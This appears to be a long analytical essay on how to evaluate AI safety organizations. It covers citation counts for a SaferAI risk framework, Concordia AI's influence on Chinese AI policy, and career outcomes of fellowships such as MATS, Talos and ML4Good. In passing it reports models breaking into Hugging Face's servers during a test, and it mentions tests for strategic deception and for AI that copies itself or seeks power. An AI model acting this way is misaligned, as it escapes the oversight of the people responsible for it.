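China is also less visible in policy documents than in journals. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, noted that China produced the second-most academic articles but ranked eighth among countries for documents in the index.

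### Counting citations to a SaferAI report

In February 2025 SaferAI published an English-language preprint, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025). Under the proposed framework, AI companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, for example no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would then set thresholds for signs of danger in a model, and for how well their safeguards must work once those signs reach their thresholds.

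Two documents that cite the framework are enough to show how the count depends on where one looks. One is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce and the British government published. The other is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later SaferAI paper. Going by what each index covers, these two documents would add the following to the framework's count:

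| Where one counts | Citations from the two documents |
|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 2 |
| Overton | 0 or 1 |
| Web of Science | 0 |
| Official EU documents | 0 |
| Any document without a SaferAI author | 0 |

Web of Science would count neither because neither is a journal article. Overton might include the Safety Report as a government document but still miss the citation, because the preprint server arXiv registers its DOIs with an agency other than Crossref. The last zero is there because Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-authored the framework and also led a chapter of the Safety Report.

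SaferAI could also report several accurate citation totals for the Safety Report alone, which has more than 1,100 references. It could report one citation for the framework, at least three for papers mainly by its own staff, or at least five if it included joint papers with other institutions.

Some evidence suggests that the Safety Report used the framework as well as citing it. The framework relies on three sources that are not about AI but are also in the Safety Report's references: a 2005 comparison of risk management standards, a 2007 guide to surveying experts and a 2015 article on how firms govern risk. But Murray could have brought them to both documents, in which case the overlap would be evidence more of his influence as a writer than of the framework's influence on independent readers.

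Other organizations outside the hubs contributed to the Safety Report in ways that a citation count would miss. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center was a core writer, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group, and AI Safety Asia and The Future Society reviewed a draft.

### Correcting the counts

Evaluators can allow for language and field by comparing a work with similar ones:

normalized score = citations of the work ÷ average citations of works in the same language, field, format and year

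Wrong language labels distort this score. About a quarter of the articles that OpenAlex labels French are in another language, often English. Suppose a French article has six citations, real French articles average two, and the mislabelled ones average ten. The average for everything labelled French is then four, so the article scores 1.5 when it should score 3. Think tank reports are also hard to score, because there may be only a handful of French reports on AI safety in a given year to compare them with.

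Evaluators can also search official documents in the local language. For a Japanese group, this means searching ministry websites and the minutes of advisory panels for the group's name and the report's title and authors, in both Japanese and English. Evaluators should search just as thoroughly for similar groups, because otherwise the group they search for most thoroughly will appear the most influential.

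Even a thorough search can miss work that reached its readers in translation. Bengio and colleagues cite South Korea's AI Basic Act through an English version by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Of some 200 consecutive references in their chapter on risk management, only one, a Chinese news article about safety commitments, has a non-English title. If foreign readers learn of a Seoul nonprofit's analysis through a Washington institute's summary, they will probably cite the institute.

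Reading each citation in context is slower than counting citations but more informative. *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (2015) recommended either doing this or asking the people who wrote the documents why they mentioned a paper. Two people can independently sort the citations into background, summary, support and criticism, and report how often they agree. Sorting separates passing mentions from real use, but the context rarely shows what the citing author believed before reading the paper.

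### Would the reader have cited something else?

A citation has little counterfactual impact if the reader would otherwise have cited an equivalent paper and reached the same conclusion. SaferAI's framework cites earlier work in the same area, including a 2023 review by Koessler and Schuett of risk assessment techniques from other industries, and a guide by Barrett and colleagues to managing the risks of general-purpose models. The Safety Report cites that review and a later version of the guide, so it would still have had sources for the general idea that AI companies should learn from older industries without SaferAI's framework.

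The framework is more likely to have mattered for its details, such as the link between acceptable risk and thresholds for safeguards. The first Safety Report came out in January 2025, a month before the framework, so comparing it with the second edition would show which of these details were new. Even if they were new, Murray, as a chapter lead, might have argued for them without a SaferAI paper to cite.

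Papers with few citations can have more counterfactual impact than widely cited ones. Suppose 20 documents cite an English paper, and each document's author would have had a 95% chance of finding an equivalent source without it. On average, one document would have lacked such a source. If two documents cite a Japanese paper, but each document's author would have had only a 20% chance of finding an equivalent, the average is 1.6 documents.

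It is unclear whether Japanese papers are that hard to replace. Pradier and colleagues found that articles in Japanese journals cite almost entirely English works, which suggests that Japanese academics could easily use an English paper instead. Officials may read less English than academics, but many governments rely heavily on foreign material. In Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's data, only 13% of the policy documents that African governments cited came from their own country, compared with 73% in Western countries other than the United States. An evaluator could ask officials who cited a Japanese paper what else they had read on the subject and whether it would have led them to the same conclusion.

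## Influence on Chinese AI policy

Someone evaluating an AI safety group's influence in Beijing will find no meeting logs and hardly any published submissions, and few officials will discuss how a rule came about. In Tokyo, an evaluator can search ministry minutes and ask officials what they have read.

### Why so little evidence is public

China has no lobbying register. Ministries often publish draft rules and invite comments, but they rarely publish the comments, so outsiders can't compare them with the final text. By that stage officials have usually consulted scholars, companies and state think tanks in private. They also leave many details to the committees that write technical standards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI, has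 not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead works through a standards committee called TC260.

The law also limits what foreign nonprofits can do. They may not engage in politics, and since 2017 they have had to either register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor or run each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Chinese organizations may not take money for their activities from foreign nonprofits that have done neither.

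In China, any link to foreigners can discredit an idea. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries coordinate to slow the most advanced AI. China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering, and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will act on AI safety only if they see it as a domestic priority, as they came to see climate change. If so, a group that persuades an official has good reason to let the official's ministry present the idea as its own. The group may still need to tell a donor abroad about its success, so an evaluator should compare what the group publishes in Chinese with what it publishes in English.

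For these reasons, the lack of a public trace is weak evidence that a group had no effect. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a group changed a rule, then finds no public trace of its idea reaching officials. In Brussels, perhaps 80% of influential groups and 30% of other groups would leave such a trace, so finding none lowers the chance to about 7%. If the figures for Beijing are 10% and 3%, the chance falls only to 19%. These percentages are invented to illustrate a real difference between the two cities. Still, the lack of a trace is not evidence that the group had influence, and a funder who always accepts secrecy as the explanation will never discover that a grant achieved nothing.

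### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the Chinese organization that foreign funders and researchers are most likely to know. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker who is also affiliated with GovAI, the British research institute, according to his profile for a Singapore AI conference (SCAI's *Brian TSE*, 2025). Another staff member, Kwan Yee Ng, handles relations with the United Nations and the international AI summits. Ng also works on Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries (Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*).

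Much of what Concordia produces is information. It publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and a recurring report on the state of AI safety in China, most recently in July 2026. It also tests advanced models on a public monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that these tests showed safeguards against misuse improving, but not safety against loss of control. That July it held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with speakers including Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has long advised the government on AI. These are all outputs, and the forum is also a sign of access.

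Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, and the host of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduced it as independent. Neither description shows who funds it, and there seems to be no public breakdown of its income. An evaluator therefore can't work out what Concordia's results cost, or whether its funders would otherwise have paid someone else to do similar work.

Many foreigners follow Chinese AI policy through Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, so an evaluator may end up judging Concordia against a baseline that Concordia itself supplied. The newsletter does report unwelcome news, however. One issue noted that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. An organization trying to exaggerate its success would probably have left that out.

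Concordia's most concrete claim to influence is its work with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In 2025 they published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method that AI developers can use to find and limit severe risks. It is separate from the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 issues. The joint framework divides a risk into three parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities that make the harm possible. For a cyberattack, these might be a model with internet access, a criminal gang, and skill at finding software flaws.

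The Laboratory then applied the method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), which assessed models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, strategic deception and AI systems that do AI research without control. A February 2026 report with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment. Both reports carry only the Laboratory's name, but the first credits the framework to the Laboratory and Concordia together. The Laboratory's repeated use of the method to test models is good evidence of uptake.

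It is less clear what would have happened without Concordia. Several Western companies had already published such frameworks, and the Laboratory had its own safety researchers, so it might have written one alone. An evaluator could check how many other Chinese developers produced similar frameworks without Concordia's help. If most did so within a year, Concordia's counterfactual impact was probably small. The drafts would also show which parts Concordia wrote.

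### Groups in China and visitors from abroad

Other organizations in China are closer to the state. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no staff of its own, include leading universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, according to AI Safety in China. Institutions like these can advise ministries and help write standards under their own names.

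Foreign groups mostly bring people together. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the March 2024 dialogue in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI development. For such a meeting to change Chinese policy, a Chinese participant has to take an idea from it and persuade an official. If the participant already held that view, the meeting may have added nothing. If the meeting changed the participant's mind, the host and the participant's institute can both truthfully claim credit for any resulting policy change.

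The hosts might also want credit for the new official dialogue on AI that China and the United States launched in May 2026, but each government had its own reasons to talk. That September they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, though Lee notes that neither agreed to slow anything down.

### Following an idea into an official text

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has shown that outsiders can trace some Chinese rules to their origins. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes rulemaking as a funnel in which a real-world problem passes through Party ideology, then debate among scholars, journalists and companies, and finally the bureaucracies that write the rule.

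*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows particular rules through this funnel. In 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became a sensation in China and made deepfakes a public concern. Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for the technology, and the CAC used it in its 2022 rules. In another case, a magazine investigated how delivery apps pushed riders into dangerous driving, and the rules on recommendation algorithms later included a clause to protect such workers.

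The case for Tencent's influence is persuasive because the term was unusual and its early uses can be dated. But Tencent's counterfactual impact is narrower than the shared term suggests, because the CAC would almost certainly have regulated deepfakes anyway. Tencent can claim credit for the name and perhaps for a milder attitude to the technology.

An evaluator can test Concordia in the same way. The phrase "loss of control" is too common to prove much, but the three-part analysis in the joint framework is distinctive. TC260 published version 2.0 of the national framework in September 2025, about two months after the Laboratory's first test report. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 grades risks by a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety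 Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to extremely serious. Intelligence and application roughly correspond to two parts of the joint framework's analysis, but scale replaces the source of the threat. The resemblance is loose enough to have arisen independently. A closer match in a future standard would be much stronger evidence of influence.

The names of drafters are another source of evidence. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgments in version 2.0 list government-linked technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Ten days after its release, TC260 openly invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Chinese national standards normally list the organizations and people who drafted them, so an evaluator can later check who took part.

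Such a list shows who had access, but not who proposed a sentence or who merely attended, and dozens of names may appear on one document. The committee's output can help a little. TC260 recently set up a working group on AI safety, and its 90-page report on AI agents identifies 11 threats, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the report deals with near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorized use of tools, so a member who joined to promote work on loss of control had at best partial success.

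### Who put loss of control on the agenda?

The dates of the main texts rule out some of the ways Concordia could have persuaded China's government to take loss of control seriously.

| Date | Text or event | What it contributed on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethics norms from an expert committee under the science ministry | AI must always remain under human control |
| September 2024 | National framework 1.0 | AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people |
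| July 2025 | First test report using the joint framework | Tests for deception and uncontrolled AI research |
| September 2025 | National framework 2.0 | Human control heads a list of principles; emergency shut-offs |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | A real case of models escaping their limits |
| September 2026 | National framework 3.0 | AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" |
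| November 2026 | Essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* | AI might threaten human survival |

The national framework already covered the concern in 2024, as AI Safety in China reported at the time, so the concern can't have originated with the joint framework. Concordia had published its first report on AI safety in China eleven months before the national framework, so the broader claim passes a hoop test on timing. But a committee of Chinese scholars had written human control into official norms in 2021, before Concordia published any of these reports.

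The scholars' own concern is therefore a strong rival explanation. Zeng Yi, who sat on that committee, warned the UN Security Council about AI and human extinction in July 2023. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, ran a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng and one of its commentators (彭 and 曾, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). A scientist with that platform doesn't need a small organization to reach officials. Concordia could still have mattered by helping such scientists meet foreign colleagues or by supplying them with evidence, and asking the scientists is probably the best way to find out.

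The idea was welcome because it suited the Party's priorities. Sheehan and Singer argue that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and that the Party fears AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI (Hengesbaugh, *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*). A government with these priorities might have demanded controllable AI even if no AI safety groups had existed. These priorities can also make officials complacent. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many in China trust strict state control to deal with a rogue system.

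Party priorities explain the details less well. The idea that an AI system might copy itself and seek power comes from the international literature on AI safety, and it could have reached TC260 in many ways. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* documents that Chinese media translate Western essays on the subject without being asked, often removing passages about the Communist Party. Chinese scientists also write papers with Western scientists, and China took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

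Imitation of foreign law is a weaker explanation. The EU's AI Act also sorts AI by risk and may have encouraged TC260 to use grades, but it has no comparable warning about AI seizing control. The events of 2026 can't explain texts from 2024 and 2025, though they may explain why the language later became stronger.

TC260 would therefore very probably have included loss of control in its framework even without Concordia. Concordia may still have influenced how the committee described the risk or which safeguards it chose. The emergency shut-offs in version 2.0 are worth tracing because they were a specific addition made soon after the joint framework.

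### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and might even endanger human survival.

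*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term as a looser "intelligence burst". Eleven days later, the journal's website ran the passage again in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (是说新语, 2026), which suggests that the editors meant it.

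The essay names no AI safety organization, though one might be tempted to count its warning as a success. It cites a July speech by President Xi Jinping, deepfakes of politicians, and AI-driven attacks on water and power systems in 2026. Most of the essay is about other matters, such as poor countries' lack of computing power and American export controls. It recommends starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects like disaster relief, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Even if an organization had supplied the warning, it would have changed only a few sentences of a long essay.

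On 24 July, the journal's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), which described how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It shares a run of 50 Chinese characters with the November essay, a list of safeguards that ends with keeping AI under human control. The shared wording probably comes from Xi's speech, which both pieces discuss, although the match is overwhelming by the usual standards of text reuse. If a nonprofit's proposals contained the same list, that would likewise be poor evidence that the nonprofit had influenced the essay, because people who write about policy in China borrow the leader's phrases.

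The difference between the two texts is more informative. The July text attributed the warning about human survival to Elon Musk, gave the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control, and quoted the sceptic Yann LeCun. By November the journal presented the danger as its own view and quoted no sceptic. Several developments in the months between may explain why its editors became more confident. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks (The Straits Times, 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which warns that AI may accelerate its own progress (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Xi also said in Washington that AI must stay under human control.

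An AI safety group may also have given a private briefing. The bylines appear to be pen names, so outsiders can't ask the authors whom they consulted. A dated paper sent to the journal with the survival warning in similar words would be smoking-gun evidence. Without one, the essay should hardly change estimates of what Concordia or any other single group achieved. The essay is better evidence about the international movement as a whole, since the July article draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips.

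### A faster AI law

In 2025 China seemed in no rush to pass a general AI law, according to AI Safety in China's reading of the government's legislative plans. A later issue described a strategy of adding AI clauses to existing laws. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

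The same agency had already promised a faster AI law on 31 July (IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026)), so the announcement was less of a turning point than it appeared. In early November China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). An organization that met the agency in September can't have caused the July promise, though it might still influence the law's text.

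AI safety incidents are the most obvious explanation for the timing. The July promise came about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that in November the agency's Wang Ruomeng mentioned the year's AI safety incidents around the world, though to argue for international cooperation. This doesn't settle whether incidents led to the promise, because officials may cite an incident to justify a decision they have already made. Xi's speech, also in July, could have produced the same promise.

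The law may also do little about catastrophic risk. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) lists support for data, computing power and algorithms among the law's aims, along with transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under looser rules. Companies would also have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A safety organization that wants credit for the law should therefore name the clause it changed.

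Evaluators have a rare opportunity here because scholars have published their own draft laws. The newsletter AI Safety in China covered an updated expert draft in 2025 and reported on more drafts in October 2026. Once the government publishes a bill, anyone can compare it with these drafts to see which of their proposals it adopted and which of its provisions came from elsewhere. An organization that can't safely publish its requests could give an outside evaluator a sealed, dated copy before the bill appears.

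## Careers: what alumni records can and cannot show

Training programmes have an application form from every student, describing the student's plans before the course could change them. These forms are similar to a sealed, dated proposal that shows what an organization wanted before a law appeared. Few programmes use them, and most instead report placements, meaning graduates who now work in the field the programme serves.

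### Placements and changed careers

Suppose an economist in Lisbon accepts a job in AI policy and takes a fellowship in the months before it starts. The fellowship's alumni records would show her as a placement, even though the fellowship didn't change her career. A compliance lawyer in Madrid who takes a course and keeps her job wouldn't appear as a placement, even if she then starts refusing contracts with AI companies that won't report safety incidents.

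In September 2026, ML4Good ran a five-day seminar in East Sussex for 19 senior professionals from 12 jurisdictions who already handled legal, governance and risk matters for their employers. Hernandez (2026), who describes the seminar in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, wants such people to tighten contracts and question AI suppliers harder in their current jobs. The number who move into AI safety jobs could be zero even if the seminar succeeded, so an evaluator would do better to compare the participants' contracts from before and after it.

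A placement adds a person to the field only if two things are true. The graduate would not have reached the job without the programme, and the employer would not have hired someone equally good instead. The number of people added is then:

people added = placements × a × b

Here a is the share of placed graduates who would not have got their jobs without the programme, and b is the share of those graduates whose employers would have found nobody as good. With 58 placements, a at 40% and b at 25%, the programme added about six people. These percentages are invented, but few programmes have published evidence that would rule them out. The formula leaves out smaller gains, such as a graduate who starts a year sooner or is slightly better than the runner-up.

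Application forms can give a first idea of how many alumni would have worked on AI safety without the course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 of 342 alumni were working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen of them already were when they applied, which leaves 105. Of those, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and 20 had shown no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course.

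The strongest claim therefore covers at most 20 people, or 6% of the alumni. BlueDot says the course helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner. That may be true, but the evidence is their own survey answers. As Holton and Yagudin found when they assessed AI Safety Camp, a course that attracts people who are already interested may get credit for career moves they would have made anyway.

### An audit of 17 programmes

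In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes audited what 17 of them had published about their results. The 17 included Talos, and most were in the main hubs or online. The auditor used AI to search for figures, then checked each one against the live page.

| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Chose outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
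| Gave a response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Published caveats next to the main figure | 2 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |

Programmes that mentioned a counterfactual had asked participants to estimate it. Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertisements. LASR Labs, a London research programme, wrote in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report. Some organizations gave different figures for the same result in different places.

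These counts cover only what programmes publish. A programme may have better evidence in its files or have shared it with a funder, but applicants and other donors can't check it.

A survey result can be almost meaningless without its response rate. In 2024, MATS, which publishes its rate, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment or control, two branches of technical AI safety research. The true share of alumni doing this work would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% if all of them were.

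The definition of a job matters nearly as much. Only 49% of the respondents had a job or internship in the field, and another 29% were doing independent research. MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of that survey, warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

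In an earlier survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People who are that determined are also the most likely to have found another way into AI safety.

### Talos and its 83 alumni

Talos Network runs an eight-week course on European AI policy, followed by a week in Brussels. It then matches its top fellows with paid placements of about six months at think tanks, governments and international organizations. In a funding appeal, it reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety.

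Talos gives both numbers, so readers can check the total. The 58 are 70% of about 83 people, but the same appeal mentions an alumni network of more than 100. An earlier appeal by Talos Network (2024) counted 66 graduates and planned for another 35 to 40 in the next two cohorts. One cohort of 17 would bring the total to 83, and two would bring it to just over 100, so the 70% probably leaves out the latest cohort. That would be reasonable, because its members had barely had time to find jobs. Dividing the 58 by about 105 alumni would give a rate of 55%.

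It is harder to tell which jobs count, because Talos doesn't define a relevant role or say when it checked. Its placement hosts include SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies. Some readers would not count a job there as AI safety work. If the 58 include people in placements, Talos funded some of the jobs it counts. To settle this, an evaluator would need to know each person's employer, job title and start date, and whether Talos was paying the salary.

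Other programmes may be counting some of the same people. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which tracks more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, found seven links between Talos and GovAI, and four between Talos and MATS. It also found that 80% of all the alumni now work in AI safety. This figure and the figure for Talos may rest on different definitions, so comparing them doesn't show that Talos is worse than average.

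Talos says that a 2025 survey of employers by 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives career advice, independently validated its success. According to Talos, the survey ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. Talos doesn't report how many employers answered or what they were asked to rank. The ranking is good evidence that employers like Talos alumni, and some evidence that the alumni do their jobs well. But employers can also like alumni who would have applied without Talos. Some respondents may also have hosted a Talos fellow for free, which would tend to make them rate Talos more highly.

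The strength of Talos's applicants makes its counterfactual effect on their careers hard to estimate. Applications rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 cohort, which had room for about one applicant in 50. People who can win such a place usually have other options. Comparing cohorts could help Talos judge how much selection matters. If the 2022 fellows, chosen from a much smaller pool, have done as well as later ones, careful selection probably isn't the main reason for its results. The comparison would have to allow for the extra time the 2022 fellows have had and for the jobs the AI Act has created since then.

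A commenter on the appeal asked whether Talos fellows reduce AI risk more than the people employers would otherwise have hired. That question is about b, which a placement rate can't measure.

### ML4Good, in Europe and beyond

ML4Good used to describe its results mainly by listing where alumni had gone, including Britain's AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, SaferAI, CeSIA and MATS. The list would be accurate even if only one graduate had gone to each. MATS is itself a training programme, and CeSIA has the same origins as ML4Good, so neither is quite the independent employer readers may imagine.

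The audit didn't cover ML4Good, but ML4Good's programme director, who posts online as jack s, wrote that the audit had nudged the organization into publishing an impact assessment previously used only in a funding application. The assessment relies on a survey of alumni. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, and published the response rate, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. It also tried to estimate outcomes for alumni who hadn't replied.

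That estimate depends on an assumption about the alumni who didn't reply. Suppose 60 of 100 alumni reply and 30 of them have relevant jobs. The total is 50 if the other 40 have such jobs at the same rate, and 40 if they have them at half that rate. Staff could narrow the range by looking up the public profiles of those who didn't reply.

ML4Good chose its measures before the survey but after the courses had run. It therefore couldn't pick whichever survey result looked best, but its staff would already have had a rough idea of how alumni were doing. The survey also had no comparison group, and ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

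ML4Good has also run courses in Brazil and Colombia. In September 2025 it held one in Singapore, apparently its first in Asia, according to *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* (2025). Nobody seems to have published career outcomes for these courses, or for any similar programme in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

The European results may not apply in Singapore. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) found that the same American job training programme had very different effects on earnings in different places and years. A graduate in Singapore has fewer AI safety employers nearby and may have to move to London. But she probably also has fewer other ways into the field, so a course there could lead to fewer placements and still make a bigger difference to each. The Singapore course used a textbook by CeSIA, so CeSIA could also claim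 part of the credit.

### Comparing near-misses

Near-miss applicants, the people who narrowly failed to get into a programme, can show roughly what would have happened to those who narrowly succeeded. The comparison works like this:

1. Before seeing any results, the evaluator chooses an outcome and a date, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. The programme supplies its old application scores. It needs the applicants' consent or another documented legal basis, because they gave their details to get into a course, not to take part in a study.
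3. The evaluator selects people just above and just below the cutoff.
4. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in looks up everyone's job in public sources, so nobody has to answer a survey.
5. The evaluator subtracts the near-misses' success rate from that of the people admitted.

ML4Good could do this with its existing records. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gaspar that a typical course gets 130 to 150 applications. ML4Good interviews about 40 people and admits about 20, leaving about 20 rejected interviewees per course. Suppose that 8 of the 20 people admitted and 5 of the 20 rejected interviewees work in AI safety 18 months later. The estimated effect is 40% − 25%, or 15 percentage points, so the course would be responsible for about three of the eight careers.

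With so few people, chance could easily produce that difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44 points, so the course might have had a large effect, no effect or a harmful one. ML4Good planned 12 courses in the year Oliveira was describing, which would give about 240 people in each group. With the same success rates, the interval would be roughly 7 to 23 points. A study needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect. It would need about 1,250 per group to detect a rise from 25% to 30%, which is more than any single programme could easily supply.

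The interviews are mainly about motivation and future plans, so applicants who do well in them are more likely to end up in AI safety with or without the course. This makes the course look better than it is. The evaluator can reduce this bias by comparing only the last five people admitted with the first five rejected, but 12 courses would then leave only 60 people in each group, and the interval would widen to about −2 to +32 points.

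Regression discontinuity makes better use of the data. The evaluator plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line below the cutoff and another above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. This accounts for stronger applicants doing better anyway, but it still needs many people with scores near the cutoff.

Some rejected applicants apply again and get in, and others take a different course, like the people who went to the Hungarian course after BlueDot turned them down. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants then measures the benefit of one programme over the next best option. A funder deciding whether to keep that programme needs this estimate, but it understates what all the programmes achieve together.

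Near-miss comparisons can also show an effect when the field has not grown. In the ML4Good example, 13 of the 40 people got jobs. If only 13 jobs were available, the course may have helped its graduates take three jobs that would otherwise have been shared more evenly between the groups. The estimate would still be 15 points, even though the same number of people would be working on AI safety without the course.

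### Objections from the people who run programmes

MATS replied to the audit that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. The auditor accepted this and pointed out that this aim makes it easier to compare participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected, since the evaluator can measure how many months each person took to find a first job. In the MATS alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The same comparison could show whether those guesses are realistic.

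Others objected that a few exceptional people account for most of a programme's impact. Someone with experience of ML4Good's admissions thought that the best three participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would provide no information about those three. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If he is right, one fellow could matter more than a whole cohort of ordinary placements, and an average would not show this.

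The auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but the auditor didn't measure it, and it fits poorly with Hobbhahn's account. The auditor conceded that a near-miss comparison measures a programme's effect only on applicants near the cutoff. Such a comparison can't settle whether the programme should exist, though it can help a funder decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60.

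Programmes may also be worse at spotting exceptional people than they think. One senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that the two who had since done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some narrowly rejected applicants will turn out to be exceptional, though a study of a few dozen people might not include any of them.

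The auditor had no complete solution for small cohorts. If several programmes pooled their data, they would have enough people to detect a moderate effect, but the pooled data would not show which programme had caused it.

A lottery among applicants of similar quality would give clearer evidence. MATS was reluctant to run one because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and because its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. But a single lottery could be useful well beyond one cohort, because it could help check non-random estimates. Chetty and colleagues used tax records and work histories to predict what trainees would have earned without training, then checked their estimates against 37 randomized trials. The estimates were about as accurate as the trials, so non-random comparisons can work very well, but the researchers needed the trials to show this.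 AI safety programmes have no published trial to check against, and their records are much less detailed.

### Would someone else have taken the job?

To estimate b, evaluators have to ask employers. At the time of hiring, they can ask who else was a finalist and what the organization would have done if the graduate hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest to this, reporting 15 cases in which it helped an organization hire someone the organization wasn't otherwise considering. Data on how long jobs stay open and how often employers advertise them again would also help.

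There are signs that b is low for junior researchers. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked full-time at AI safety organizations in 2025. The shortage seems to be of experienced managers, mentors and grantmakers. But even some experienced people struggle to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals from other industries who had made substantial efforts to join the field. A programme can still save employers time by screening applicants, but that is a smaller benefit than adding a researcher.

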